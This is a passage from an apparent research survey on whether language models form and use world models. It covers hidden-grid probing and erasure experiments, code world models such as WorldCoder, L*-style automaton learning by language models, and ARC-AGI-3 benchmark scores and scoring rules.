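The change was positive in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and statistically significant in 12 after correcting for 15 comparisons. The other three all involved the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows three of the combinations and the average of all 15, as falls in the log probability of the correct answer. A fall of 0.1 means the probability drops by about 10%.

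| | Map erased: 0 worlds | Map erased: 16 worlds | Random edit: 0 worlds | Random edit: 16 worlds | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, four-by-four grid | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.052 | +0.158 |
| 8B, five-by-five grid | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.013 | +0.007 |
| 14B, three-by-five grid | −0.022 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.018 | +0.156 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.176 | 0.062 | +0.112 |

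On average, erasing the map did no more damage with 16 demonstration worlds than with none. It did more damage in eight of the 15 combinations and less in the other seven. In 14 of the 15, the difference between the effects of erasing the map and making a random edit changed mainly because the random edit became less harmful.

Matsutani and colleagues' reading is defensible. Demonstration worlds may make a model more robust in general. If so, it is a sign that the map matters more when the damage from erasing it doesn't shrink along with other damage. With 16 demonstration worlds, erasing the map also did more damage than the random edit in 9 of the 15 combinations, compared with 1 of 15 with no demonstration worlds.

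However, this interpretation depends on the random edit being a fair measure of general damage, and that edit may push hidden states outside their normal range. If demonstration worlds mainly made the models better at handling such unusual states, the difference would grow even if their use of the map stayed the same. A better control would remove some other property of the words that varies as much as their positions do.

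The erasure was also far from complete, which may have hidden some of the map's importance. In the smallest model, with 16 demonstration worlds, new probes still scored 0.68 at layer 20 after 20 rounds of erasure, down from 0.76, and 0.69 at layer 36, down from 0.74.

With 16 demonstration worlds, the token just before the answer put a larger share of its attention on the walk, relative to the rule examples, than with no demonstrations. This fits the idea that models make more use of the walk. It could mean the model is reading the map, but a model that eliminates candidates also has to check the walk for unused words.

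The other measurement is harder to explain by elimination. Lepori and colleagues had found that words lose some of the grid structure when they reappear in the rule examples. Matsutani and colleagues found, in four models and on three graphs, that the hidden states of those words fitted the graph better as the number of demonstration worlds grew. Answering by elimination would not obviously require this better fit. The result suggests that information about positions was reaching the rule examples, where a model would need it to work out the rule, but the researchers did not test whether erasing it there made the answers worse.

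The internal evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence, and the two kinds come from different models. The interventions were done on open models, mostly Qwen3, and shuffling the walk hardly changed the Qwen3 models' scores. The commercial models clearly used the walk, but outsiders can't inspect or edit their hidden states.

### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tested solved cases from other worlds on four existing benchmarks, using Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models. Performance on all four was better than with prompts that had no solved cases, though each improvement could have a simpler explanation.

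Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must find the rule that links them and apply it to a new input. The researchers treated each rule as a world and put solved puzzles with other rules before the one the model had to solve. The models had two attempts and rarely got a whole grid right, so the researchers scored them by the share of correct cells.

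A model can get a high score on this measure without working out any of the rules. One puzzle in the prompts gives a four-by-four grid with some blank cells, which the solver must fill so that every row and column contains each of four colours once. Only six cells are blank in the test grid, so returning the input unchanged gets 10 of 16 cells right, or 62.5%. Many ARC puzzles change only part of the grid. A rise in this score could therefore mean that the solved puzzles taught a model only to return a grid of the right size that looks much like the input. The score is evidence that a model has found more of the rules only if it is higher than the score a program would get by copying the input.

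Mind2Web tests whether a model can choose the next action on a web page, such as which button to click. The researchers used 1,373 steps from 177 tasks and gave the model solved cases from other websites. The prompt requires a letter, an action and sometimes a value, in a fixed format. The solved cases show the model this format and how the next action depends on the previous ones. Both would help even a model that had learned nothing about how the website works.

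For Othello, the prompt gave between 8 and 52 moves without naming the game, and the model had to supply a legal next move. Each solved case came from a different game. Elimination is again a possible shortcut, because a legal move is always to an empty square. After 50 moves, only ten squares are empty, and most empty squares are playable that late in the game. A model could learn from the solved cases to name a square missing from the list of moves, and it would often be right without tracking any discs. Testing only early positions, where many empty squares are illegal, would make this shortcut less useful.

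### Using a map or recognising the task

Demonstration worlds may have taught the models how to use a map, or they may only have clarified the question. Without a demonstration world, the prompt is rather obscure. It contains a list of fruit followed by pairs of fruit, with no explanation of either and no statement that the pairs depend on the list. The only instruction is to complete the pattern. A person might also fail at this and then do well after one solved example.

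Research on simpler tasks shows that examples often work by identifying the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that each example contributes a small "task signal", and that a model's representation of the task is roughly the sum of these signals. When some examples are ambiguous, the model gives more weight to the clear ones. *文脈内学習におけるタスク指向情報除去のメカニズム*, a Japanese-language paper by 趙, 楊 and colleagues, describes almost the reverse process. Without examples, a model's representation of a question mixes information about several possible tasks, and examples filter out everything except the intended one. The researchers also steered the model towards the intended task without examples, by applying a filter directly to its hidden states.

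Li, Campbell and colleagues describe several earlier studies that restored a model's ability to do a task by taking a representation from a prompt with examples and inserting it into a prompt without them. Experimenters could similarly take the average shift that demonstration worlds produce in the hidden states of a grid walk, and add it to those hidden states when the prompt has no demonstrations. If accuracy rose, and fell again when they shuffled the walk, the model could already use the map and had needed only a cue. Matsutani and colleagues found that this shift is nearly at right angles to the hidden state just before the answer, which earlier work has used to transfer a task. However, two unrelated directions would also be nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions.

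The result would still be useful if the models needed a cue, because they might be able to use a map when the prompt is clear even if they don't when it is obscure. Some of the earlier failure would then be due to not recognising the task. That can't explain all of the failure, since the same models did much better when they were given the coordinates and equally unexplained rule examples.

A cue also can't supply the arrangement of words in a new world, or the direction of the move, which only the rule examples determine. When a commercial model answers correctly because of the order of the words in the walk, it got that information from the question's own world. The evidence suggests that those models do use the new structure, at least as a network of neighbours.

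It is unclear how flexible that use is, because every demonstration world used the same rule. A model could learn a fixed routine for moving two steps and be unable to do anything else with the grid. Experimenters could check this by giving each demonstration world a different rule, such as "one down" or "two left", and then asking about a rule that none of them used. They could also ask which of two words is farther from a third, since a routine for moving two steps would not answer that question.

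## Working the structure out in written reasoning and in programs

The models in most of the hidden-grid experiments had to answer immediately, so they had to do all the work in their hidden states. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps first. Each token it writes becomes part of its context and passes through all the layers, starting from the first. If a model works out only in its last few layers that "pear" is below "lemon", it can write this down, and its early layers can then use the fact when processing later tokens.

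### From a walk to a written grid

The fruit prompt described earlier shows what the written steps could look like. The first step is to list which words appear side by side in the 48-word walk. This gives 16 of the grid's 24 pairs of neighbours, including these:

- "cherry" with "lime", "fig", "apple" and "cucumber"
- "berry" with "lime" and "cucumber"
- "strawberry" with "apple" and "fig"
- "citrus" with "lime" and "peach"
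- "lemon" with "peach" and "pear"

The second step is to place the words. "Cherry" has four neighbours, so they must surround it. "Berry" is next to both "lime" and "cucumber", so it belongs in the corner between them. "Strawberry" belongs in the corner between "apple" and "fig" for the same reason. That leaves two possibilities, because "lime" could be opposite either "apple" or "fig". Suppose the model tries "apple" first:

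| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| | fig | strawberry |
| lime | cherry | apple |
| berry | cucumber | |

One rule example pairs "lime" with "fig", so on this grid the rule would be "one up and one right". Another example pairs "citrus" with "strawberry". But the word one down and one left of "strawberry" is "cherry", so this grid is wrong. The model can cross it out and put "fig" opposite "lime":

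| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| citrus | apple | strawberry |
| lime | cherry | fig |
| berry | cucumber | banana |

The rule is now "two right", which puts "citrus" directly above "lime". The walk confirms that they are neighbours. The pair "lemon" and "cherry" puts "lemon" to the left of "lime", and "pear" fits in the gap below "lemon".

The third step is to apply the rule. Two places to the right of "pear" is "cucumber", which is the correct answer.

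Writing lets the model find a contradiction after a wrong guess and start again, which is hard to do in a single pass through the layers. The finished grid also contains the eight pairs of neighbours that the walk never showed, such as "citrus" and "apple".

### Reasoning models on hidden grids

Lepori and colleagues gave their rule task to four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a 1,500-word walk through a grid, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours from a line. In a walk of that length, each pair of neighbours on the five-by-five grid appears about 37 times on average, so the models had plenty of evidence. The GPT-5 models had no limit on how much they could write. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens, a limit that early trials suggested made little difference.

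Some of the models did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. A line is much easier to reconstruct in writing because each word has at most two neighbours, so a model can start at one end and follow the chain. On a grid, it has to work out which words form squares and how the squares fit together.

The researchers then looked for the step that failed, using the two Gemini models. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, both models got nearly everything right, so they could work out the rule from examples. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both models' descriptions in separate prompts and accepted any that mentioned the right grid, even if they didn't place any words on it.

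The trouble was therefore probably in placing the words. A model can guess that 16 words, each with two to four neighbours, form a four-by-four grid without knowing where any of them goes. In a further test, the researchers told models the grid's size and explained that the examples linked one position to another. This helped, but the models still made mistakes.

Removing the written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off completely, but limiting it to 128 tokens often lowered accuracy on both the rule task and predicting the next word of a walk. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning can be turned off, and the model often did much better without it, especially when predicting the next word of a walk on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states instead of on faulty written steps. A simpler explanation is that predicting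 the next word requires only copying, and a long written analysis gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on late-2026 models with reasoning switched on. Matsutani and colleagues report that suppressing written reasoning lowered accuracy for some of the newer models and graphs they tested. Since GPT-6.1 Terra did well even with it suppressed, it would be surprising if current models still did badly on a four-by-four grid when allowed to reason in writing.

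### Writing the world as a program

A model that has written out a grid must still read it correctly every time it uses it. If it writes a program instead, a computer can do the reading. Researchers call such a program a code world model. It takes the current state of a world and an action, and returns the next state. Systems that build one usually repeat four steps:

1. *Propose.* The language model writes a program that might describe the world.
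2. *Run.* The program predicts what each recorded action should have done.
3. *Compare.* The system checks the predictions against what happened.
4. *Revise.* The language model receives some of the failed predictions and rewrites the program.

An early example is the system that Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built with GPT-4. If s is a state, a an action, s′ the state that followed and D the record of everything observed so far, the program T must satisfy

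T(s, a) = s′ for every (s, a, s′) in D.

A second function specifies which outcomes earn a reward, and a planner searches for actions that lead to those outcomes. The rules of the world don't depend on the goal, so a new goal only requires changing the second function. This makes the knowledge in T flexibly deployable, in the sense used earlier. Many programs can fit a short record, and WorldCoder favors those in which the goal is reachable, so that the planner has something to try.

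Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built a working program from its first 50 actions. Methods that train a neural network by trial and error needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. A language model that reasoned in writing before each move, without a program, solved only 15% of basic levels.

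The 50 actions are less impressive than they look, because Sokoban dates from 1982 and its rules were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. WorldCoder may have mostly identified the game and written down rules GPT-4 had already learned. But that training was clearly not enough for GPT-4 to play well without the program.

Also in 2024, Dainese, Merler and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to decide which draft program to work on (*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*). The search builds a tree of programs and spends more effort on promising branches while still exploring others. The language model can extend a program, correct a wrong prediction or fix a crash. Each program's score is the share of recorded outcomes it predicts correctly.

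For most of the 18 test environments, the system had ten recorded runs of at most 100 steps each. It also had a written description of how each environment worked, so the language model was partly translating it into code. GPT-4 Turbo's programs predicted 91% of outcomes correctly in environments with a fixed list of actions, but 40% in those with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

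In a simplified fantasy game, the researchers also measured how useful the programs were for planning. On their scale, 0 matches random play and 1 matches planning with the real game. A perfect program scored 1, but one that predicted 71% of outcomes correctly scored 0.31. Another, built with a version of WorldCoder's method, predicted 64% correctly and scored −0.06.

Dainese and colleagues found that programs in their other tests often mispredicted how a game ends. Endings are rare in the recordings, so getting them wrong hardly lowers accuracy, but a planner can't aim for a win that the program doesn't predict. A high average score for predicting the next state is therefore weak evidence that a world model is useful.

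Both systems assumed that an action always has the same result. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), later systems can write programs that include chance, but researchers had not tested them in complex random environments.

### Revising a theory in code or in words

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, an agent that plays Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. In one example of a failed prediction, the agent forms the sentence "rock is flag". Its program predicts that the rock will stay where it is, but in the game the rock turns into a flag. The language model receives the predicted and actual outcomes and adds a rule that this sentence turns rocks into flags.

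TheoryCoder plans by first choosing broad steps, such as "move to the rock" or "form this rule", and then using its program to find the key presses that carry them out. Ahmed and colleagues report that this worked much better than having a language model plan directly. However, the researchers supplied the broad steps, so the agent learned only part of its model of the game from play.

A theory doesn't have to be code. In Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, the theory is a list of statements in English, which the system puts into a language model's prompt to improve its predictions. The test world is a small text game in which water makes seeds grow, small animals need one grown plant to grow, and large animals need two. A second copy of the model proposes new statements. If H is a list of statements, its score is

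score(H) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, H),

which is higher when the observed outcomes are less surprising. The system always accepts a new list that scores higher than the old one. It accepts a worse one with probability exp(new score − old score), so a list that scores 2 points lower still has a 14% chance. Occasionally accepting a worse theory helps the search escape from one that is only locally good.

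Statements improved the predictions for every kind of event with all four fixed ways of collecting observations, though the amount of improvement depended on the method. But the process used 60,000 observations, 150 in each of 400 rounds, for a game whose main rules fit in a sentence, probably partly because the language model was small. Levy and colleagues gave the agent no goal, so the experiment measured prediction and not whether the statements were useful for anything else.

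### Coding agents in unfamiliar games

The strongest results come from coding agents, which can write files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over many hours. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract video games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and every action affects the score. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

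*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes each game as a Python program. It starts every game with blank templates and some general tools, but no files from earlier games. One tool checks whether the agent's program reproduces every recorded screen exactly. The agent then plans inside the program. Another tool carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

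This result doesn't show that the program was responsible. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept only a written description of the game, the second also kept a program, and the third received regular prompts to simplify the program. The fourth also had to make its program reproduce past screens, and had tools to check this. The table shows their scores out of 100, which depend on how many levels the agent completed and how many actions it used compared with people new to the game.

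| Model and reasoning effort | Description | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | | | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | | | 98.8 |

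A better model with more room to reason usually mattered more than the form of the world model. With GPT-5.5, requiring a program without the checks lowered the score. The checked program did best in every row, but in most settings it used about two to three times as many tokens as the written description. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with only a written description.

The agents with only a description could still write and run short pieces of code, so their results don't show that prose is enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public. Rodionov hid the games' names, but a model might still recognise a game from its screens. The near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of learning new worlds than the same scores on unpublished games would be.

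Checking a program against past observations can't show that it is right about new situations. In one game, the agent with the checked program scored 4.8 using GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the agent with only a description scored 90.6. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision. After the May experiments, he had suggested that an agent may settle on a wrong model too early and then keep refining it instead of looking for another.

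The next table shows roughly how much experience these systems used. The rows are not directly comparable, because the worlds differ in difficulty and some language models started with more information about them.

| System | Experience used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Sokoban | 50 actions | A program that also worked on levels with more boxes |
| Dainese and colleagues | Usually 10 runs of up to 100 steps, plus a description | 91% of outcomes right with a fixed list of actions |
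| Levy and colleagues | 60,000 observations | Better predictions in a simple text game |
| Rodionov, checked program, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | About 42 actions per level | All 183 levels, where the human baseline is about 94 actions per level |

### Whether a program is the model's own world model

Most definitions of a world model, including the formal one given earlier, place it inside the network. A Python file is outside the network, so by these definitions it can't be the language model's world model, however accurate it is.

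There is still a good case for counting the program. It describes the particular world the agent encountered, and a planner can use it for goals it wasn't written for. If a bridge closes, someone can change one line and the planner will reroute every path that crossed it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this approach as moving the world model out of the network's computation and into something that people can inspect, replay and verify. Nobody can yet do that with a grid in the hidden states. The case is even stronger for written reasoning, because the text goes back into the network and produces new hidden states, which the model can use to answer.

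The main objection is that the language model may never represent the world as a whole. It could fix the program one failed prediction at a time until the program passes every check, and the result might be far more coherent than anything in the model's hidden states. Tang and colleagues say that their language model builds a simulation of the world rather than acting as one.

A language model can write down a game's rules correctly and still play much worse than a search algorithm that uses them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program for Connect Four that predicted every tested move correctly. A search algorithm using that program then beat the same language model 29 games to 1. Much of the search's advantage comes from looking many moves ahead.

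The text or program may also have little effect on the answer. WorldCoder avoids this problem because its planner chooses nearly every action by running the program. But the agents in Rodionov's July comparison chose their own actions and could ignore the files they had written. Written reasoning has the same problem, and Lepori and colleagues say the relationship between a model's written steps and its hidden states is still hard to understand.

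Experimenters could test this by editing the text, much as they edit hidden states. In the fruit example, they could swap "cucumber" with "plum" in the grid a model has written out, then ask for the answer. Neither word appears in the rule examples, so the swap would not contradict them. If the model answered "plum", it would be using the written grid. If it still answered "cucumber", it would be getting the answer from somewhere else. Experimenters could similarly test a coding agent by changing one rule in its notes between levels and checking whether its next moves followed the new rule.

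Until someone runs such tests, it seems fairest to credit the program to the whole system, including the planner and the checking tools. The system's success is good evidence that a language model can help build a usable model of a new world, but weak evidence about what the language model's hidden states contain.

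## Discovering a hidden world by acting in it

In the hidden-grid experiments, the experimenters decided what the model saw, and a long enough random walk covered the whole grid. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to collect its own evidence. Suppose it faces a door, a button and a lever, and the button opens the door only when the lever is up. Pressing the button twenty times with the lever down teaches the agent nothing after the first press. If the agent presses the button while the lever happens to be up, the door opens, and the agent may conclude that the button alone opens it. It then has to notice when a later press fails and revise the rule instead of pressing again.

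An agent can therefore fail in several ways. It may explore badly and miss the crucial evidence, or infer the wrong rule from good evidence. It may forget a rule it has worked out, or remember the rule and still plan badly. All four failures can lead to the same low score, so experimenters need a way to tell them apart.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Researchers can study this with a hidden finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, like the turnstile described earlier. The actions are symbols, and the automaton accepts a string of symbols if reading it leaves the automaton in one of its accepting states. The learner can't see the states, but it can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and either learns that the proposal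 is correct or receives a counterexample, which is a string that only one of the two automata accepts.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that always finds the hidden automaton this way. L* keeps a table. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes its rows as prefixes, which are strings that each lead to a state, and its columns as suffixes, which are endings that may distinguish one state from another.

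Suppose the automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s. L* starts with only the empty string as prefix and suffix, and proceeds like this:

1. It asks about the empty string. The answer is yes, because zero is even. Call this state A.
2. It asks where one more symbol leads. The string "0" gets a yes, like the empty string, so L* provisionally treats it as A again. The string "1" gets a no, which matches no known state, so L* adds a state B.
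3. It does the same from B. "10" gets a no, so it leads to B, and "11" gets a yes, so it leads to A.
4. Every step from a known state now leads to a known state. L* proposes an automaton in which 0 changes nothing and 1 switches between A and B, which is correct.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query, and L* never had to revise its proposed automaton. It does need a revision if the hidden automaton instead accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The answers to the same five membership queries are then yes, yes, no, no and no. L* again proposes a two-state automaton, which accepts only strings without any 1s.

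The counterexample might be "111". It shows that "1" and "11" lead to different states, although the automaton rejects both, because adding a 1 turns only "11" into a string that the automaton accepts. L* adds "1" as a suffix, and the table then has three different rows:

| Prefix | Accepted as it stands | Accepted with another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |

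Each wrong proposal exposes at least one new state in this way, so L* never needs more equivalence queries than the automaton has states. The tests in the taxi experiments used the same idea of a state.

### Language models with the same questions

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) let six language models ask these questions about 80 random automata. The automata used two symbols and had two to nine states, with 20 in each of four size groups. A model could ask up to twice as many questions as L* or the newer algorithm TTT, whichever needed fewer. Both algorithms identified every automaton.

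Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 85% of the automata with four or five states, but no model found more than 25% of those with eight or nine. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned in only some of its turns, found 15% of the automata with four or five states. Three models that did not reason in writing (GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) found none with four or more states. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 55% of all the automata, but would have found none if limited to the number of questions the better algorithm needed.

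On the smallest automata, the models asked about as many questions as TTT. In successful runs, four of them averaged between 2.5 fewer and 2.6 more. On automata with eight or nine states, Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs took 45.8% more questions than TTT.

Guessing probably explains much of this pattern. There are only 24 different two-state automata over two symbols, but tens of thousands with four states. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an automaton that accepts nothing, then one that accepts everything, then one that accepts any string containing a "b", and the third was correct. L* needed six questions for the same automaton and TTT needed nine. A person might well guess the same way, but most large random automata don't follow a rule that anyone could state in a sentence.

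The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of L*, and a model that followed it exactly would have found every automaton. Menaged and colleagues found no run with the same queries in the same order as either algorithm. In 92.5% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro also made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which L* never does. Memorised algorithms therefore don't seem to explain the successes, and neither do memorised answers, because the automata were random.

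To separate bad exploration from bad inference, the researchers gave the evidence from each failed run to three older algorithms that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If at least one of them found the hidden automaton, the researchers concluded that the model had enough evidence but failed to use it. Otherwise, they attributed the failure to the model's choice of questions. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker models failed mostly because of their questions. This division is rough, because an algorithm can guess the right automaton before the evidence rules out the alternatives, or miss one that a better reasoner would find.

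The models also wasted more turns as a run went on. After about 60 turns, even the most consistent one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, spent about a fifth of its turns repeating a question or proposing an automaton that earlier answers had ruled out.

Some of this may be a failure to remember. Every earlier question and answer stayed in the prompt, but the researchers discarded the models' reasoning after each turn and told them to output only their next question. The models had to work out the states again from a growing list of strings, dozens of times per run. L* would also do badly if it lost its table after every question. Letting the models keep notes would show how much this mattered. If they could write programs, the test might be too easy, since an agent could implement L*, which would reveal little about its ability to infer a world.

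### Exploring first and answering later

In the automaton task, the model knows from the start what it has to find. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest that separates exploration from the questions that follow. An agent first interacts freely with an environment, then faces a test about it. The paper's benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to small two-dimensional grid worlds whose objects move and interact. It has three kinds of test:

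- *Masked-frame prediction.* The agent works out what a hidden part of a sequence of screens contained.
- *Planning.* The agent acts to bring about a given outcome.
- *Change detection.* One of the rules changes while the agent is interacting with the world, and the agent has to report when.

In an example world, clicking a cloud makes rain and rain puts out fires. In a prediction test, the agent might have to say whether a fire hidden just after a click is still burning. In a planning test, it might have to put out one fire and leave another alight. In a change-detection test, rain might stop putting out fires halfway through. The agent gets full marks for naming the moment of the change, partial marks for noticing late and none for naming an earlier moment.

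Change detection resembles the earlier example of a closed bridge, because the agent must know the old rule well enough to notice when that rule no longer holds. Together, the three tests also check whether an agent can use what it learned for more than one purpose, which most of the hidden-grid experiments did not check.

People did better on AutumnBench than the reasoning models of 2025. Part of the gap may be because people had interactive tutorials while the models had written descriptions. Newer models may also have narrowed or closed the gap.

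If an agent fails only the planning tests, it probably plans badly. If it fails all three kinds, it may have explored badly or drawn the wrong conclusions, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Experimenters could find out by giving a model the record of a person's exploration and checking whether its answers improve. Having memorised other games should help a model less than usual, because the designers chose structurally novel worlds. But they also chose worlds that people find intuitive, so everyday knowledge about objects could still help a model guess the rules.

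Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee good planning. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model wrote programs to model small worlds in which the player sees only part of the surroundings. For a world with four rooms, 40 of 49 programs matched the true rules exactly, but using them gave a return of only 0.049, when the best possible was 0.639. The remaining difficulty was tracking what the player couldn't see and planning with limited computation.

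### The games and scoring of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions that Rodionov's coding agents played, combines all these demands. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own tests and 55 for a competition. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Later levels recombine the rules of earlier ones, so a player must learn the rules, not just a winning sequence of moves.

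The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, then

level score = (h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15, according to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, with weights that rise in step with the level number. If an agent completes only the first three levels of a six-level game, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, its score for the game is

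(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 7%.

The squared penalty makes trying everything a poor strategy. A 2025 preview ranked agents mainly by the number of levels they completed. Its rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

People solved all 135 games. The technical report bases h on the upper median of human players, roughly a typical result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from the launch in March 2026, describes a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. It also gives a maximum of 100% per level. Scores from different months may therefore not be exactly comparable.

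### Scores with and without the model's reasoning

The ARC Prize foundation, which organises the benchmark, reports scores for two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, but he rejects software made for the benchmark.

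Scores have risen quickly. By July, Claude Opus 5 had solved five games that no model had solved before (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | | The Decoder |
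| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | | Faisal |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the automaton experiment, scored near the bottom of this scale in March. The games are harder in some ways, because they have no equivalence query to confirm a theory or supply a counterexample. But models have improved so much since March that the automaton results are probably out of date too.

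GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI described the gain as a tripling, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold, so the two scores may not cover the same games. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning kept.

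Keeping the reasoning also made reasoning effort matter much less. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. This is probably because the standard setup makes the model work out much of the game again before each action, and extra effort helps it do so.

The strongest models seem to lose points mostly because they have trouble remembering. A model that couldn't explore, infer the rules or plan would do badly in both setups. This argument doesn't extend to older models, because GPT-5.6 Sol still missed most of the points when it kept its reasoning. Remembering also takes some skill in choosing what to write down, and Claude Fable 5.2's score shows how much a model can do with notes alone.

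ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking a game's state and planning moves. This is close to a written world model. But the adapter preserves the reasoning in a form outsiders can't read, so they can't run the editing test suggested earlier for coding agents' notes.

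### Systems with added search and code

Teams in the ARC-AGI-3 competition can add their own software. Their entries run on hidden games without network access, so they can't call the large commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. An Austrian team came second, 1.40 points behind, and an Nvidia team was another 11.86 points back, according to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs had already won a mid-year prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code.

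These systems are further evidence that memory matters. The winner of the competition's paper prize gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions, and let it search that record with code.

Added software can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that people had built special software for, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The software's builders had probably done much of the exploring and inferring themselves. The Decoder concludes that perceiving the screen was not what held the model back, but the result doesn't establish this, because the software may have helped with perception too.

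*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle, ahead of planning. A model that receives the screen as a grid of numbers may not recognize a group of cells as one object. The paper reports an official score of 16.53 on the hidden games. Perception probably no longer limits the strongest models much, given the near-perfect scores with provider adapters, but it could well limit the smaller models that teams can run offline.

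### What memorised game knowledge could explain

A model can't have memorised games it has never encountered, but it may have learned what such games are usually like. Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, but notes that the score doesn't show that it was trained on the actual games.

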